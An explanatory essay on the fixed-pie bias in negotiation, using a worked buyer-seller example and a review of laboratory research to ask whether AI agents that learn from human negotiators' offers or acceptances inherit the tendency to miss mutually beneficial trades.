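# Fixed-pie bias and missed trades in AI agents that learn from human negotiators

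## What is a missed trade, and what is the fixed-pie bias?

The fixed-pie bias is negotiators' tendency to assume, without checking, that the other side wants the opposite of what they want and cares about each issue exactly as much as they do. The name refers to a pie of fixed size, where a bigger slice for one person means a smaller slice for the other. Psychologists have studied the bias since the 1980s, mostly by giving pairs of people a bargaining task scored in points and comparing the deals they reach with the deals they could have reached. Developers now build AI systems that bargain for people or mediate between them. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that AI mediators use more language supporting trade-offs than human mediators do. The bias is relevant to these systems, some of which learn from what human negotiators say and accept.

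### A deal over three issues

Suppose A is buying equipment from B, and they have to settle the delivery date, payment terms and handover location. A wants early delivery and late payment, while B wants late delivery and early payment. Both prefer the same location, but neither has said so.

Points show how much each side cares about each issue. A earns 70 points if it gets its way on the delivery date, 20 on payment terms, and 10 on location. B earns 20, 70, and 10, respectively. A halfway outcome on any issue gives each side half its points for that issue. Neither side sees the other's points, and each would rather walk away than sign a deal that earns it less than 40.

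The obvious compromise is to meet in the middle on every issue, which gives A 35 + 10 + 5 = 50 points and B 10 + 35 + 5 = 50. Both totals are comfortably above 40, and both sides may be satisfied. But if A gets the delivery date it wants, B gets the payment terms it wants, and the handover takes place where both want it, each gets 70 + 10 = 80 points, 30 more than by splitting the difference.

Most of that gain comes from an *integrative trade*, an exchange in which each side concedes on the issue it cares less about. Negotiation researchers also call this logrolling. De Dreu (2014), in a review of the psychology of deal-making, describes it as conceding more on the less important issues and holding firm on the vital ones. Compared with the split, A gives up 10 points on payment terms and gains 35 on delivery, while B gives up 10 on delivery and gains 35 on payment terms, so each gains 25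 points overall.

The other 5 points apiece come from the location, which is a *compatible issue*, meaning that both sides want the same outcome, whether or not they notice it. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, explain the idea with two people sharing a pizza. If both are hungry, they have to compete for the slices, but if both like cheese, they have no conflict over how much to put on top. By splitting the location, A and B each gave up 5 points to accommodate a wish that the other did not have.

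*Distributive bargaining* is bargaining over shares of a total that the parties treat as fixed, typically by splitting the difference on each issue. Sometimes the total really is fixed, and a single negotiation can include some items whose total value is fixed and others whose total value depends on who gets them. In an example from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. One agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing; its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. If the first agent takes the books and its partner takes the hat, neither gives up anything it values. The balls are worth 4 points in all to either agent, so any points one agent gains from them are points the other loses. Once the books and the hat are allocated this way, the total is 16 however the agents divide the balls.

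That total is the *joint value* of a deal, the sum of what it is worth to the two sides on the scales the study gives them. For A and B, the joint value is 100 for the split and 160 for the trade. Adding one person's points to another's assumes a common scale, which an experimenter can set but which does not exist in ordinary life. Each side prefers no deal to one worth less than 40 points to it, and this threshold is its *reservation value*. It usually reflects what the side could get elsewhere. In *PieArena* (2026), a ranking of language models on realistic negotiations, for example, each party has a private fallback that applies if the talks fail.

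*Pareto efficiency* can be judged without measuring both sides' values on a common scale. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change to it would help one side without hurting the other, and the set of all such deals is the Pareto frontier. The 50/50 split is not Pareto-efficient, because the 80/80 deal is better for both sides. When there are few enough options, one can list every deal and check which are efficient. If A and B can settle each issue only at either end or halfway, there are 27 possible deals, of which five are efficient. Their values to A and B are 10/100, 45/90, 80/80, 90/45 and 100/10. Only the middle three give both sides at least their 40 points.

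Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the same by computer in *Mind or Message?* for language models that negotiate over five issues with five possible settlements each, 3,125 possible deals in all. Their scenarios contain two issues that the sides weight differently, one that they weight equally but want settled in opposite ways, one compatible issue, and one that matters little to either side. A and B face a smaller problem of the same kind.

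An efficient deal can be unfair, and switching to it from an inefficient deal can leave one party worse off. In the deal worth 90 to A and 45 to B, for example, A gets its delivery date, the two split the payment terms, and both get the location they want. This deal is efficient and exceeds both parties' reservation values, but B would have done better by splitting everything. A missed trade occurs only when the parties sign one deal while another was available that both would have preferred.

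### What A sees

Two sensible people may sign the 50/50 deal because each misjudges what the other wants. A knows its own points but has to guess B's, and under the fixed-pie bias A assumes that B gives each issue the same weight but wants the opposite outcome. A therefore thinks B assigns 70 points to late delivery, 20 to early payment, and 10 to holding the handover somewhere A does not want it. When A looks at the 80/80 deal, it sees 80 points for itself but only 20 for B, from the payment terms. If B makes the same mistake, it sees 80 for itself and 20 for A.

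Let A's weights be w₁, w₂ and w₃, which add up to 100, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be how far A gets its way on each issue, from 0 to 1. The deal is worth w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ to A. A imagines that B has the same weights and gets whatever A does not, so A thinks the deal is worth w₁(1 − s₁) + w₂(1 − s₂) + w₃(1 − s₃) to B, which equals 100 minus A's own value. A therefore believes that every possible deal has a joint value of 100, and has no reason to look for one with a higher joint value.

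| Deal | Worth to A | Worth to B | Joint value | Worth to B, as A sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split all three issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Split delivery and payment, shared location | 55 | 55 | 110 | 45 |
| A gets delivery, B gets payment, split location | 75 | 75 | 150 | 25 |
| A gets delivery, B gets payment, shared location | 80 | 80 | 160 | 20 |
| A gets delivery, split payment, shared location | 90 | 45 | 135 | 10 |

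The bias also limits how much A expects to get. If A assumes that B, like A, needs 40 points, then A expects B to refuse any deal worth more than 60 to A. The 80/80 deal seems to A to give B too little, so A never proposes it, even though A would have good reason to accept it if B proposed it.

Research supports the assumption that people copy their own weights when they estimate the other side's. Pietroni, van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *Emotions as strategic information*, describe the fixed-pie perception as negotiators' assumption, when they lack information about the other side, that it wants the same things and values them in the same way. *Egocentrism drives misunderstanding in conflict and negotiation* (2014) tested this copying directly in three experiments with multi-issue negotiations. Participants judged the issues that mattered more to them to matter more to their opponent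 as well, whatever the opponent's real interests, and their picture of the opponent followed their own priorities more closely than the opponent's. They became more accurate when the experimenters directed their attention to the opponent's interests. The belief can also be seen before any bargaining has gone wrong. Thompson and Hastie, in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found it in negotiators' numerical estimates, ratings and comments while thinking aloud, though many of them became less biased as the negotiation went on.

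Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, quotes a Cold War example of fixed-pie reasoning. Congressman Floyd Spence held that the Russians would accept an arms treaty only if it was in their best interest, and that if it was, "it can't be in our best interest." The first claim is sensible enough, since it amounts to saying that the other side has a reservation value, but the second assumes that a treaty can't benefit both sides, which is the fixed-pie bias.

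The fixed-pie assumption is sometimes true. Bazerman observes that when two people haggle over a piece of jewellery in a bazaar and price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. Pietroni and colleagues also accept this, but they give an example of where the assumption fails. A car salesman may care more about delivery time than price, while the buyer cares more about price. The salesman is unlikely to volunteer this, so the buyer may finish the conversation still believing the assumption. It is a bias because the buyer holds it without checking.

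### Two errors in one

A makes two separate mistakes about B. A misjudges how much B cares about delivery and payment, where their interests do conflict, and sees a conflict over the location, where there is none. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, called the first the fixed-sum error and the second the incompatibility error, and found that negotiators who made one seemed no more or less likely to make the other.

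If A and B both recognise that they want the same location but still misjudge each other's weights, they settle the location at once, split the rest, and get 55 points each. If they both know the true weights but still believe that they disagree about the location, they trade delivery for payment, split the location, and get 75 each. Misjudging the weights therefore loses them far more points in this example, but only because the location carries so few. If it carried 50, the ranking of the two errors could easily be different.

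Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, nevertheless call the failure to notice compatible interests "even more dramatic". One can see why, since an integrative trade requires one side to give something up and trust the other to give up something in return, while a compatible issue requires no concession. Thompson (1995), in *They saw a negotiation*, defines the incompatibility error as the belief that the other party's interests are completely opposed to one's own when they are in fact completely compatible. In Bazerman's illustration, a company wants better-trained staff because they would be more flexible, and its employees want the training because it would make their jobs more secure. An employee who assumes that management will not want to grant it may settle for less training than either side wanted. Such outcomes are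 common enough that Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, could review 32 experiments on them.

### Two kinds of agent

A *proposal agent* is an AI system that suggests complete deals to the parties, as a mediator or on behalf of one side. It can learn from people in two quite different ways.

One is *imitation learning*, which means training a model to produce the moves that people made in recorded examples. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 written negotiations in which pairs of online workers divided books, hats and balls, each worker seeing only his or her own values for the items. Their basic model received one worker's values and learned to predict the dialogue word by word, and then the final division. Training made the words that people had actually written more probable. The points that a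 worker earned played no part in this objective, so a clumsy negotiation counted for as much as a clever one. (The same researchers went on to train other versions for points.)

The other way is to learn what people accept. An *acceptance model* is trained on human decisions or ratings to predict how likely a given person is to accept a given deal. The clearest early case concerns opinions rather than deals. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in Britain to write their views on political questions and then rate statements that a language model had drafted as possible common ground. They used the ratings to train a second model that predicts how far a person would agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion. To produce a statement for a new group, the system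 drafts 16 candidates, predicts every member's agreement with each, combines the predictions (by averaging them in the main version) and picks the candidate with the highest score.

Parts of more recent systems do related work. The negotiating agent in *ASTRA* (2025) chooses its offers partly by the estimated probability that the partner will accept, though that estimate comes from a simulated partner. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) includes a module that predicts what each user values. In the scenario tested, the module's error was 36% lower than that of human mediators.

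If a large file of negotiations between pairs like A and B contains mostly splits, an imitating agent in A's seat learns that a person there would probably offer some version of meeting halfway. If nobody in the file ever offered delivery in exchange for payment terms, the agent has no example of that trade to copy. An acceptance model learns from people's answers to offers instead of the offers themselves. It predicts whether A would take a deal worth 80 points to A and whether B would take a deal worth 80 points to B, and it may correctly predict that both would accept a deal that no pair ever discussed.

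Bakker and colleagues preferred ratings to demonstrations by expert writers for a related reason. They point out that a model trained on demonstrations can copy even the poor ones, which makes it worse at the goal the demonstrations were meant to serve.

Predicting which deals people will accept does not necessarily solve the problem. The ratings and decisions also come from people, and if people turn down good trades because they misread them, an accurate acceptance model will predict the refusal. The model also only scores the deals it receives. Something else has to propose them, and if it imitates human negotiators, it may never propose the 80/80 deal.

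An AI agent can learn from human negotiators by copying their offers or by predicting what they will accept. Does it also pick up their tendency to overlook trades that would leave both sides better off? If so, how could it find those trades and propose them to people who are not looking for them?

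## How often do people miss trades that would help both sides?

How much an AI agent can learn from human negotiators depends partly on how often they miss trades. Warsitzka (2020), in *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces*, pooled 217 laboratory studies and found that negotiators who reached a deal got, on average, about 85% of the highest possible joint value. That is less impressive than it sounds, because in one of Warsitzka's experiments a pair could get 75% just by splitting every issue down the middle.

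### The standard task

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Two people act out an invented negotiation, such as one between a buyer and a seller or an employer and a job candidate. Each gets a private table showing how many points every possible settlement of each issue is worth to them. They talk for a limited time and either sign a deal or walk away. The researchers then compare the deal's combined points with the highest total that the two tables allow.

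In Warsitzka's experiment, 73 pairs of students had half an hour, including preparation, to agree on issues with made-up names such as Rhodinium and Toranium. Each student received five euros whatever the outcome. Some pairs negotiated five issues and others nine, but the possible totals were the same.

| Version | Joint value of splitting everything | Highest joint value | Average reached | Share of the maximum | Share of the gain over splitting |
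|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five issues | 94,000 | 126,000 | 115,865 | 92% | 68% |
| Nine issues | 94,000 | 126,000 | 111,083 | 88% | 53% |

The last column better shows how much the pairs missed because it includes only gains beyond the compromise, which pairs can reach without any insight into each other's priorities. By that measure, the pairs with five issues found about two-thirds of what a good trade could add, and the pairs with nine found just over half.

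Very different sets of deals can also produce the same average. A and B together get 100 points if they split everything and 160 at best, so an average of 85% of the maximum across many such pairs would be 136 points. That could mean that 60% of the pairs made the full trade and 40% split everything, or that nearly every pair signed the lopsided but efficient deal worth 90 to A and 45 to B, 135 in all, and so missed no trade. Some researchers avoid this problem by scoring deals for Pareto efficiency, but most of the studies that Warsitzka pooled reported only joint points.

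### What negotiators believe, and when they learn better

Thompson and Hastie suspected that people settle for poor compromises mainly because they misread what the other side wants. In two studies, they compared the accuracy of negotiators' judgments with how well those negotiators did. Most people began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Negotiators learned during the talks that both sides could gain, mostly within the first few minutes. Those who judged the other side accurately did better, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

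A and B can illustrate why timing might matter. Suppose they settle payment terms first, by splitting them, and then learn each other's true weights. A now wants its preferred delivery date but has nothing left to give B in return, since they agree about the location. Unless they reopen the payment terms, they will split delivery too and finish with 55 points each. If they had learned the weights before settling payment, they could have had 80 each. Thompson and Hastie's result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who learn quickly may also be better negotiators in other ways.

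In a companion chapter, Thompson and Hastie report that people's beliefs before negotiating had no relation to their results, while their beliefs after the first five minutes did. They find this encouraging because it suggests that a novice who arrives with the wrong idea can still do well by dropping it early. That seems right, but the initial belief could still do harm. If almost everyone starts with the same mistaken belief, it can't explain why some pairs do better than others. Beliefs can help explain those differences only once some people have changed their minds.

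The fixed-sum error and the incompatibility error are unrelated, so how often people make one is a poor guide to how often they make the other. When a task allows both errors, the figures for joint value combine their effects.

### Issues on which both sides agree

Compatible issues, on which both sides want the same outcome, provide the simplest test. Bazerman describes a simulation in which Thompson had pairs negotiate eight issues, two of them compatible. He reports that 39% of the pairs failed to reach the shared preference on at least one of those two. Bazerman credits the result to Thompson but doesn't name the experiment.

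The 39% is the share of pairs that missed at least one of their two compatible issues, not the chance of missing any given issue. That chance is between about 20%, if each of those pairs missed only one, and 39%, if each missed both.

The other 61% did not necessarily understand the situation either. Bazerman adds that negotiators who settled on the shared preference often believed they had beaten the other side on that issue. Likewise, A could get the location it wanted, count this as a victory, and never learn that B had wanted it too. The deal would still look perfect on that issue in the researchers' records, so the share of pairs in which somebody misread a compatible issue was probably higher than 39%.

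Thompson and Hrebec call such failures the lose-lose effect and conclude from their review that it is pervasive. They also point out that people sometimes accept the worse outcome even when they realise they want the same thing, so a bad deal on a compatible issue does not by itself prove that the negotiators misunderstood each other.

In *They saw a negotiation*, Thompson had outsiders watch a negotiation. Observers with no side to support were more likely than the negotiators to detect the compatible interests, so at least some of the evidence was there in the conversation and the negotiators overlooked it.

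### More issues, more missed value

Adding issues to a negotiation, as negotiators are often told to do, gives them more to trade but also more to keep in mind. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared joint gains across 38,063 negotiations from experiments with different numbers of issues. Up to three issues, the number made no significant difference. Beyond three, negotiators achieved less of the possible joint gain. The number of issues had no detectable effect on how often talks failed.

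Warsitzka's earlier analysis of 22,914 negotiations put the turning point at five issues. Beyond that, each additional issue was associated with a drop in joint results of about 2.3 percentage points of the maximum. Joint results fell beyond the threshold in both analyses, but the exact threshold may be unreliable because one analysis put it at three issues and the other at five. Both analyses also compare different studies, and a task with eight issues may differ from a task with three in other ways.

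The experiment with the made-up minerals is better evidence on this point, because Warsitzka randomly assigned pairs to five or nine issues and kept the possible totals the same. Pairs with nine issues still did worse. Video recordings showed that pairs sorted long lists into packages and bargained over one package at a time. That makes a long list manageable, but if the issue you care about is in one package and the issue I care about is in another, we may never think of trading them. Pairs with nine issues created an average of 4.1 packages with no trade that could help both sides, compared with 1.5 for pairs with five.

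Part of the difficulty may also come from the number of possible deals. Both versions had 45 settlement options in total. The long version had nine issues with five options each, which combine into nearly two million possible deals. The short version had five issues with nine options each, which combine into about 59,000. A and B have an easy task by comparison, with three issues and 27 possible deals.

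### More people at the table

Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, found that having more parties can weaken the fixed-pie bias. In three studies, people about to negotiate with several others held weaker fixed-pie beliefs than people about to negotiate with one. Montgomery (2020), in *Research*, a summary for Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the first study compared pairs with groups of three and measured beliefs after people had prepared but before they started to talk. The other two studies checked that the difference did not come from cues in the original materials. Kern and colleagues also pooled their unpublished data to get a cautious estimate of the size of the difference, because publishing only successful studies can exaggerate an effect.

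The groups and pairs reached equally efficient deals. Kern and colleagues argue that weaker fixed-pie beliefs led the groups to bargain more cooperatively, which made up for the added complexity. But the groups held these beliefs before the negotiation, and Thompson and Hastie found that such early beliefs were unrelated to results among pairs, so it is unclear how much of the outcome they explain.

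By contrast, an older experiment with 182 participants, *Is bigger better?* (Traavik, 2011), found that groups of four parties showed more fixed-pie bias than pairs and reached worse deals, even though the groups shared more information about their priorities. Groups of four may differ from groups of three, and the negotiation tasks also differed. Kern and colleagues support their claim about beliefs with more studies, but the two results together give little reason to think that adding parties reliably helps people find trades.

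Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found in *Team negotiation* that joint profit rose when at least one of the two sides was a team. Teams discovered more trades and more compatible interests than people negotiating alone. When a team was present, negotiators also exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately. Teams of friends did worse than teams of people who weren't friends. Warsitzka's pooled data also show an advantage for larger teams, of about 2.2 percentage points of the maximum for each extra negotiator per side.

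### Students, invented points and guaranteed trades

Among tasks with at least five issues, Warsitzka found that joint results were about 5 percentage points lower in studies that rewarded performance, with the number of issues held constant. This suggests that students bargaining over imaginary minerals don't miss trades simply because a flat fee gives them little reason to try. But this is a comparison between studies, so something else may account for the difference. One possible explanation, which Warsitzka raises, is that people who believe in a fixed pie respond to higher stakes by fighting harder for a bigger share.

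The choice of participants creates another problem. In a review of the research up to that time, *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, Thompson (1990) concluded that personality seems to matter little to how people bargain, but noted that this may be partly because the participants were so similar. Culture may also matter. *Negotiation strategy*, a meta-analysis of 3,899 negotiations, found that the usual measures of how people negotiate predicted joint gains in Western samples but not in samples from East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. That finding is about strategy and doesn't establish how common the fixed-pie bias is outside the West, but it is a reason not to assume that results from Western students hold everywhere.

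Point tables probably bias estimates of missed trades in both directions. People given a table know exactly what they want, which real negotiators often have to work out for themselves, and they can easily see that giving up 10 points to gain 35 is a good exchange. But the tables are fixed, while a real buyer and seller can bring up a new issue, such as a service contract, or draw on what they know of each other from earlier deals.

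The most serious objection is that these experiments always include a trade that would help both sides, because researchers need one to test whether people find it. Warsitzka excluded tasks without such a trade, as well as all field studies. Participants who believe in a fixed pie are therefore always wrong in these experiments, though some of them would be right outside the laboratory.

The share of real negotiations with a missed trade is the share that contain a trade worth making, multiplied by the share of those in which the parties miss it. Laboratory studies estimate only the second share, because they build a worthwhile trade into every negotiation. If the 39% miss rate from Thompson's simulation also applied to real negotiations with compatible issues, people would miss a trade in about 20% of all negotiations if half had such issues, or about 4% if a tenth did.

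Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many negotiations allow trades that would help both sides. Bazerman holds that only a small percentage are purely distributive, since business deals usually involve delivery, financing, service and much else besides price. This is plausible for business deals, but Bazerman gives no count. The claim also leaves open how large the gains are, and small gains may not be worth the time needed to negotiate them.

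The laboratory task is also far from typical of everyday negotiation. ESMT Berlin describes a study that prompted 302 people at random moments over a week to report on their latest interaction. More than 30% of interactions involved some form of negotiation, but the exchange of offers and concessions made up only 2.7%, according to therapytoronto.ca's *Negotiation is a routine part of daily life*, a copy of the business school's announcement. Simply trying to reach an agreement was almost four times as common. Experiments with point tables are therefore weak evidence of how often two friends choosing a restaurant, for example, miss an option that would be better for both.

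The laboratory findings still matter because they show that people often fail to find an available trade when they have time to talk. But we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in negotiations in general.

### Does practice help?

Negotiating experience helps a little. In Warsitzka's pooled data, experienced negotiators got about 2.4 percentage points more of the maximum than inexperienced ones, which is around a sixth of the average shortfall of about 15 points. Experience did not clearly reduce the losses that came with longer lists of issues.

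Warsitzka counted people as experienced if they had taken a negotiation course or training, were bargaining in a simulated market, or were on their second or third task of the same kind. A student on a third practice round counts, so the figure may not apply to a diplomat or a union official with twenty years in the job.

The evidence on working professionals is mostly anecdotal. When Bazerman asked executives why they had missed mutually beneficial trades in a simulated negotiation, they said they hadn't known such trades were possible. Many of them had presumably negotiated for years, but ordinary experience may do little to correct this, because negotiators rarely learn the other side's priorities. If A and B sign the 50/50 deal, neither has reason to suspect that it could have had 80.

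## Does the error lie in what people offer, what they accept or what they believe?

A and B each know what their own points are worth and are wrong only about the other side, so the fixed-pie bias should affect only some of what they do in a negotiation. This matters for training AI agents because developers can collect at least four kinds of human judgment: the offers people make, their decisions to accept or refuse, their guesses about what the other side will accept, and their ratings of how fair or good a deal is.

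### Following one belief through four judgments

Suppose, as in the first section, that A thinks B's points always equal 100 minus A's and that B also needs at least 40.

A's decision about whether to sign doesn't depend on that belief. A adds up its own points, gets 80, sees that this is more than 40 and signs. The bias may make A quicker to sign, because 80 points is more than A thought B would agree to. If A were well informed, it would know that B would also accept the 90/45 deal, and it might hold out for that.

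A bases its guesses about B on the false belief. Of the 27 possible deals, ten give both sides at least 40 points. A correctly expects B to accept five of these and wrongly expects B to refuse the other five, the ones that give A its delivery date, which include every version of the trade. Among the deals A would sign, it also expects B to accept two that are actually worth only 15 and 10 points to B.

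A's offers depend on both its own values and its guesses about B's. If A proposes whatever is best for itself among the deals it expects B to accept, it will suggest splitting delivery and location and using its own preferred payment terms. A expects this deal to give itself 60 points and B 40, but B would get only 15 and refuses. A may well conclude that B is stubborn and retreat towards the even split.

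Real negotiators often open by asking for more than they expect to get, so A might still start by demanding early delivery, but it has no reason to pair that demand with early payment for B. A could get the same 80 points from a deal that gives it early delivery, splits the payment terms and puts the handover where neither side wants it. That deal is worth 35 to B, while trading early delivery for early payment is worth 80. A thinks both are worth 20 to B, so it can't tell which B would prefer.

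The accuracy of A's ratings depends on what A is asked. A should rate accurately how good the 80/80 deal is for A. If asked whether the deal is fair, A calls it lopsided, because A believes the split is 80 to 20. If asked how good a deal is for both sides together, A gives every deal the same total of 100. A can also rate a deal as fairer than it is. A deal worth 45 to A and 90 to B looks nearly even to A, though B gets twice as much.

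| Deal | Real worth to A / B | Would A sign? | Does A expect B to sign? | Division as A sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets delivery, B gets payment, shared location | 80 / 80 | Yes | No | 80 / 20 |
| Split all three issues | 50 / 50 | Yes | Yes | 50 / 50 |
| Split delivery, B gets payment, shared location | 45 / 90 | Yes | Yes | 45 / 55 |
| Split delivery, A gets payment, split location | 60 / 15 | Yes | Yes, just | 60 / 40 |

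This reasoning assumes a negotiator who is certain the pie is fixed and cares only about their own points. Real people hold the belief more or less strongly, and some care how the other side does. If A cared about B's result, A might hesitate to sign a deal that seemed to leave B with 20, so the false belief would also affect what A accepts.

### Checking the derivation against experiments

The prediction about offers fits what people do. In *Missed opportunity for creating value in negotiations*, Ritov and Moran (2008) studied what they call an integrative gambit offer, in which negotiators volunteer more on one issue than the other side demanded, without lowering the deal's total value to themselves. For example, if B has proposed splitting everything, A could give B its payment terms outright and ask for the delivery date, which would raise A's total from 50 to 75. Ritov and Moran found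 that such offers improve joint results, but people seldom make them and don't make them more often as they gain experience with the task.

Ritov and Moran suggest causes other than the fixed-pie bias. One is loss aversion, where a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good. Another is anchoring within each issue, where a figure already proposed pulls later offers towards it. Loss aversion would have to be severe to stop A in this example. A gives up 10 points on payment and gains 35 on delivery, so a lost point would have to hurt more than three and a half times as much as a gained point pleases. Anchoring seems the likelier obstacle, because once B has asked for half on payment, offering all of it is an odd reply. If Ritov and Moran are right, human offers would contain too few trades even if everyone understood the other side, and an agent that copied those offers would learn these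 habits as well as the bias.

In *Initial Perceptions in Negotiations*, Moran and Ritov (2002) compared how inexperienced negotiators in a hypothetical negotiation responded to opening offers that contained a trade and to distributive ones. The negotiators did not necessarily find the trades more attractive, and seeing one did not seem to weaken their fixed-pie assumption.

That result is compatible with the claim that A would gladly accept the 80/80 deal. The claim was only that A judges a deal by the points A gets, and a trade is not always worth more to the person receiving the offer. Suppose B offers either the 45/90 deal or one that splits delivery and payment and puts the handover where neither wants it, worth 45 to each. A gets 45 points either way, so A has no reason to prefer one to the other. The result does count against the more hopeful idea that people will recognise a good trade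 when they see it.

Opening with a trade still produced higher profits, both for the side that made the offer and for the two sides combined, because people's counter-offers followed the composition of the opening offer beyond what its overall value would predict. Negotiators can therefore reach a better deal by opening with a trade, even if they don't change their minds about the other side.

In a later pair of experiments, *Experience in integrative negotiations* (Moran and Ritov, 2007) distinguished between knowing which issues an opponent cares about and knowing what the opponent would gain from a particular offer. Here too, experience improved joint results even when people had not learned what the opponent would gain, but knowing this improved them further. Guessing whether B will accept a deal requires this second, harder kind of knowledge. A might learn that B cares most about payment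 and still not work out that the 80/80 deal leaves B 30 points better off than the split.

The experiments on egocentrism in the first section provide the most direct evidence about guesses. Participants were not asked to predict which offers the other side would accept, but anyone who starts out wrong about the other side's priorities will probably predict this badly.

People also have to notice an offer before they can accept it. *To Match or Not to Match?* points out that when a negotiator proposes a mutually beneficial trade after competitive bargaining, the counterpart may miss the change. If this is common, some apparent refusals in transcripts come from people who didn't notice what the other side was offering. An experimenter can avoid the problem by showing people a complete deal and asking for a yes or no.

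None of these studies compared all four judgments in the same people. They support the predictions about offers and guesses fairly well, but the prediction that a fixed-pie believer would accept a generous trade rests more on the arithmetic than on their findings.

### Why people guess wrong

Bottom and Paese, among others, have proposed that the fixed-pie belief comes from projection, meaning that people who know little about someone else rely on what they know about themselves. Psychologists have found a similar habit outside negotiation. They call it the false consensus effect, and it leads people to overestimate how many others share their beliefs and values.

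Projection explains only part of the bias. If A projected everything onto B, A would think that B also wanted early delivery and late payment, and would see nothing to argue about. Instead, A assumes that B gives each issue the same weight as A does but wants the opposite outcome. On the location, projection alone would have given A the right answer. Something else must cause the reversal, perhaps just the experience of being on opposite sides of a negotiation, since a buyer who wants a low price is usually right to think that the seller wants a high one. Separate causes would also fit Thompson and Hastie's finding that the fixed-sum and incompatibility errors are unrelated.

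De Dreu connects projection with a lack of effort. Negotiators face complex and uncertain information, so they take shortcuts and fill in gaps from their own point of view. If that is right, people with a reason to think harder should rely less on the fixed-pie assumption.

De Dreu, Koole and Steinel tested this in *Unfixing the fixed-pie* (2000) by holding some negotiators accountable for how they negotiated. In the first experiment, people negotiated face to face, and accountability reduced their fixed-pie beliefs and led to more integrative agreements. Accountable people might simply have told each other more, so the second experiment held the exchange of information constant. Accountable negotiators still revised their beliefs. Accountability had an effect while people were taking in information about outcomes, which suggests that accountable negotiators read the same evidence more carefully.

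If B gives no hint that it cares about payment, A can't discover this by thinking harder. But the second experiment shows that evidence alone may not be enough, because people without a reason to examine it can keep their first assumption. Developers might therefore get better examples from negotiators who had to justify their conduct to someone than from online workers who finish a task and leave, though the experiments did not compare those groups.

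Emotions can also be evidence of a negotiator's priorities. Pietroni and colleagues note that negotiators are often reluctant to reveal their priorities and suspicious of what the other side reveals, so they tested whether anger and happiness could convey priorities instead. In their first experiment, 98 students in Amsterdam each played a seller of computers who had to agree with a buyer on the quality of a hard disk and a monitor. The disk was worth up to 33 points to the student and the monitor up to 17. The buyer was a computer program, though the students thought it was another participant. After each of three offers from the student, the program expressed anger or happiness about each issue and asked for something better.

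Students whose buyer was happy about their disk offers and angry about their monitor offers developed weaker fixed-pie beliefs than students whose buyer showed the same emotion on both issues. Their demands on the disk also moved further above their demands on the monitor. When the buyer was instead angry about the disk and happy about the monitor, students developed stronger fixed-pie beliefs and demanded more on the monitor than on the disk, although the monitor was worth about half as much to them.

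The buyer in this experiment came close to stating its priorities in its written messages, so Pietroni and colleagues ran a second experiment with 64 students in Chieti, Italy. The students negotiated a new manager's company car and annual bonus trip, and saw photographs of an angry or happy face that supposedly came from a hidden webcam. The results followed the same pattern. Similarly, B might look relaxed when A asks for early delivery and cross when A asks for late payment, and A could infer that B cares more about payment.

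These results concern priorities, and can't show whether emotions help people notice an issue on which both sides want the same thing, such as the handover location. One measure asked which issue mattered more to the buyer. The other, which only the first experiment used, compared the points students had on each issue with the points they thought the buyer had. By the formula that Pietroni and colleagues give, positive and negative differences within an issue cancel out, so a student who thought the buyer wanted the same outcomes as they did, with the same weights, would get the same score as a perfect fixed-pie believer.

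The change in demands may also have a simpler explanation: negotiators tend to concede more to someone who seems tough, so the students may have given way wherever the buyer was angry without working out why. The measured change in beliefs makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Still, the buyer's emotions were scripted, and students followed them whether they pointed towards a trade or away from one, so anger can mislead people about priorities as easily as it can inform them.

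People can revise the fixed-pie belief during a negotiation, and their offers change with it. An early offer in a transcript should therefore reflect the bias more than a late one from the same person, at least if the two sides have learned something about each other in between.

### Marking down the other side's proposals

A can judge its own gains accurately because the experimenter has given it a table of points. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out what a deal is worth, and their answer can depend on who proposed it. *Reactive devaluation* is the tendency to value a proposal less because an opponent made it. It is the main way people's own acceptances, and not just their guesses about others, could become unreliable.

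Bazerman describes the best-known example, a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to assess a nuclear arms reduction proposal by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The interviewer told one group that the proposal was Gorbachev's and implied to another that it came from President Reagan.

| Whom people thought the proposal favoured | Gorbachev named as author | Reagan named as author |
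|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union | 56% | 27% |
| Both sides equally | 28% | 45% |
| The United States | 16% | 27% |

Summaries of this study differ on the size of the effect. Bazerman reports that 44% of the Gorbachev group and 72% of the Reagan group thought the proposal was even-handed or favoured the United States. Another version gives 44% and 90%. Changing the name therefore made a difference of either 28 or 46 percentage points. Both are large, but the smaller number is safer to rely on because Bazerman's breakdown of the answers makes it easier to check.

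The effect also appears among people living through a conflict. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. The participants rated it less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought the other side had proposed it.

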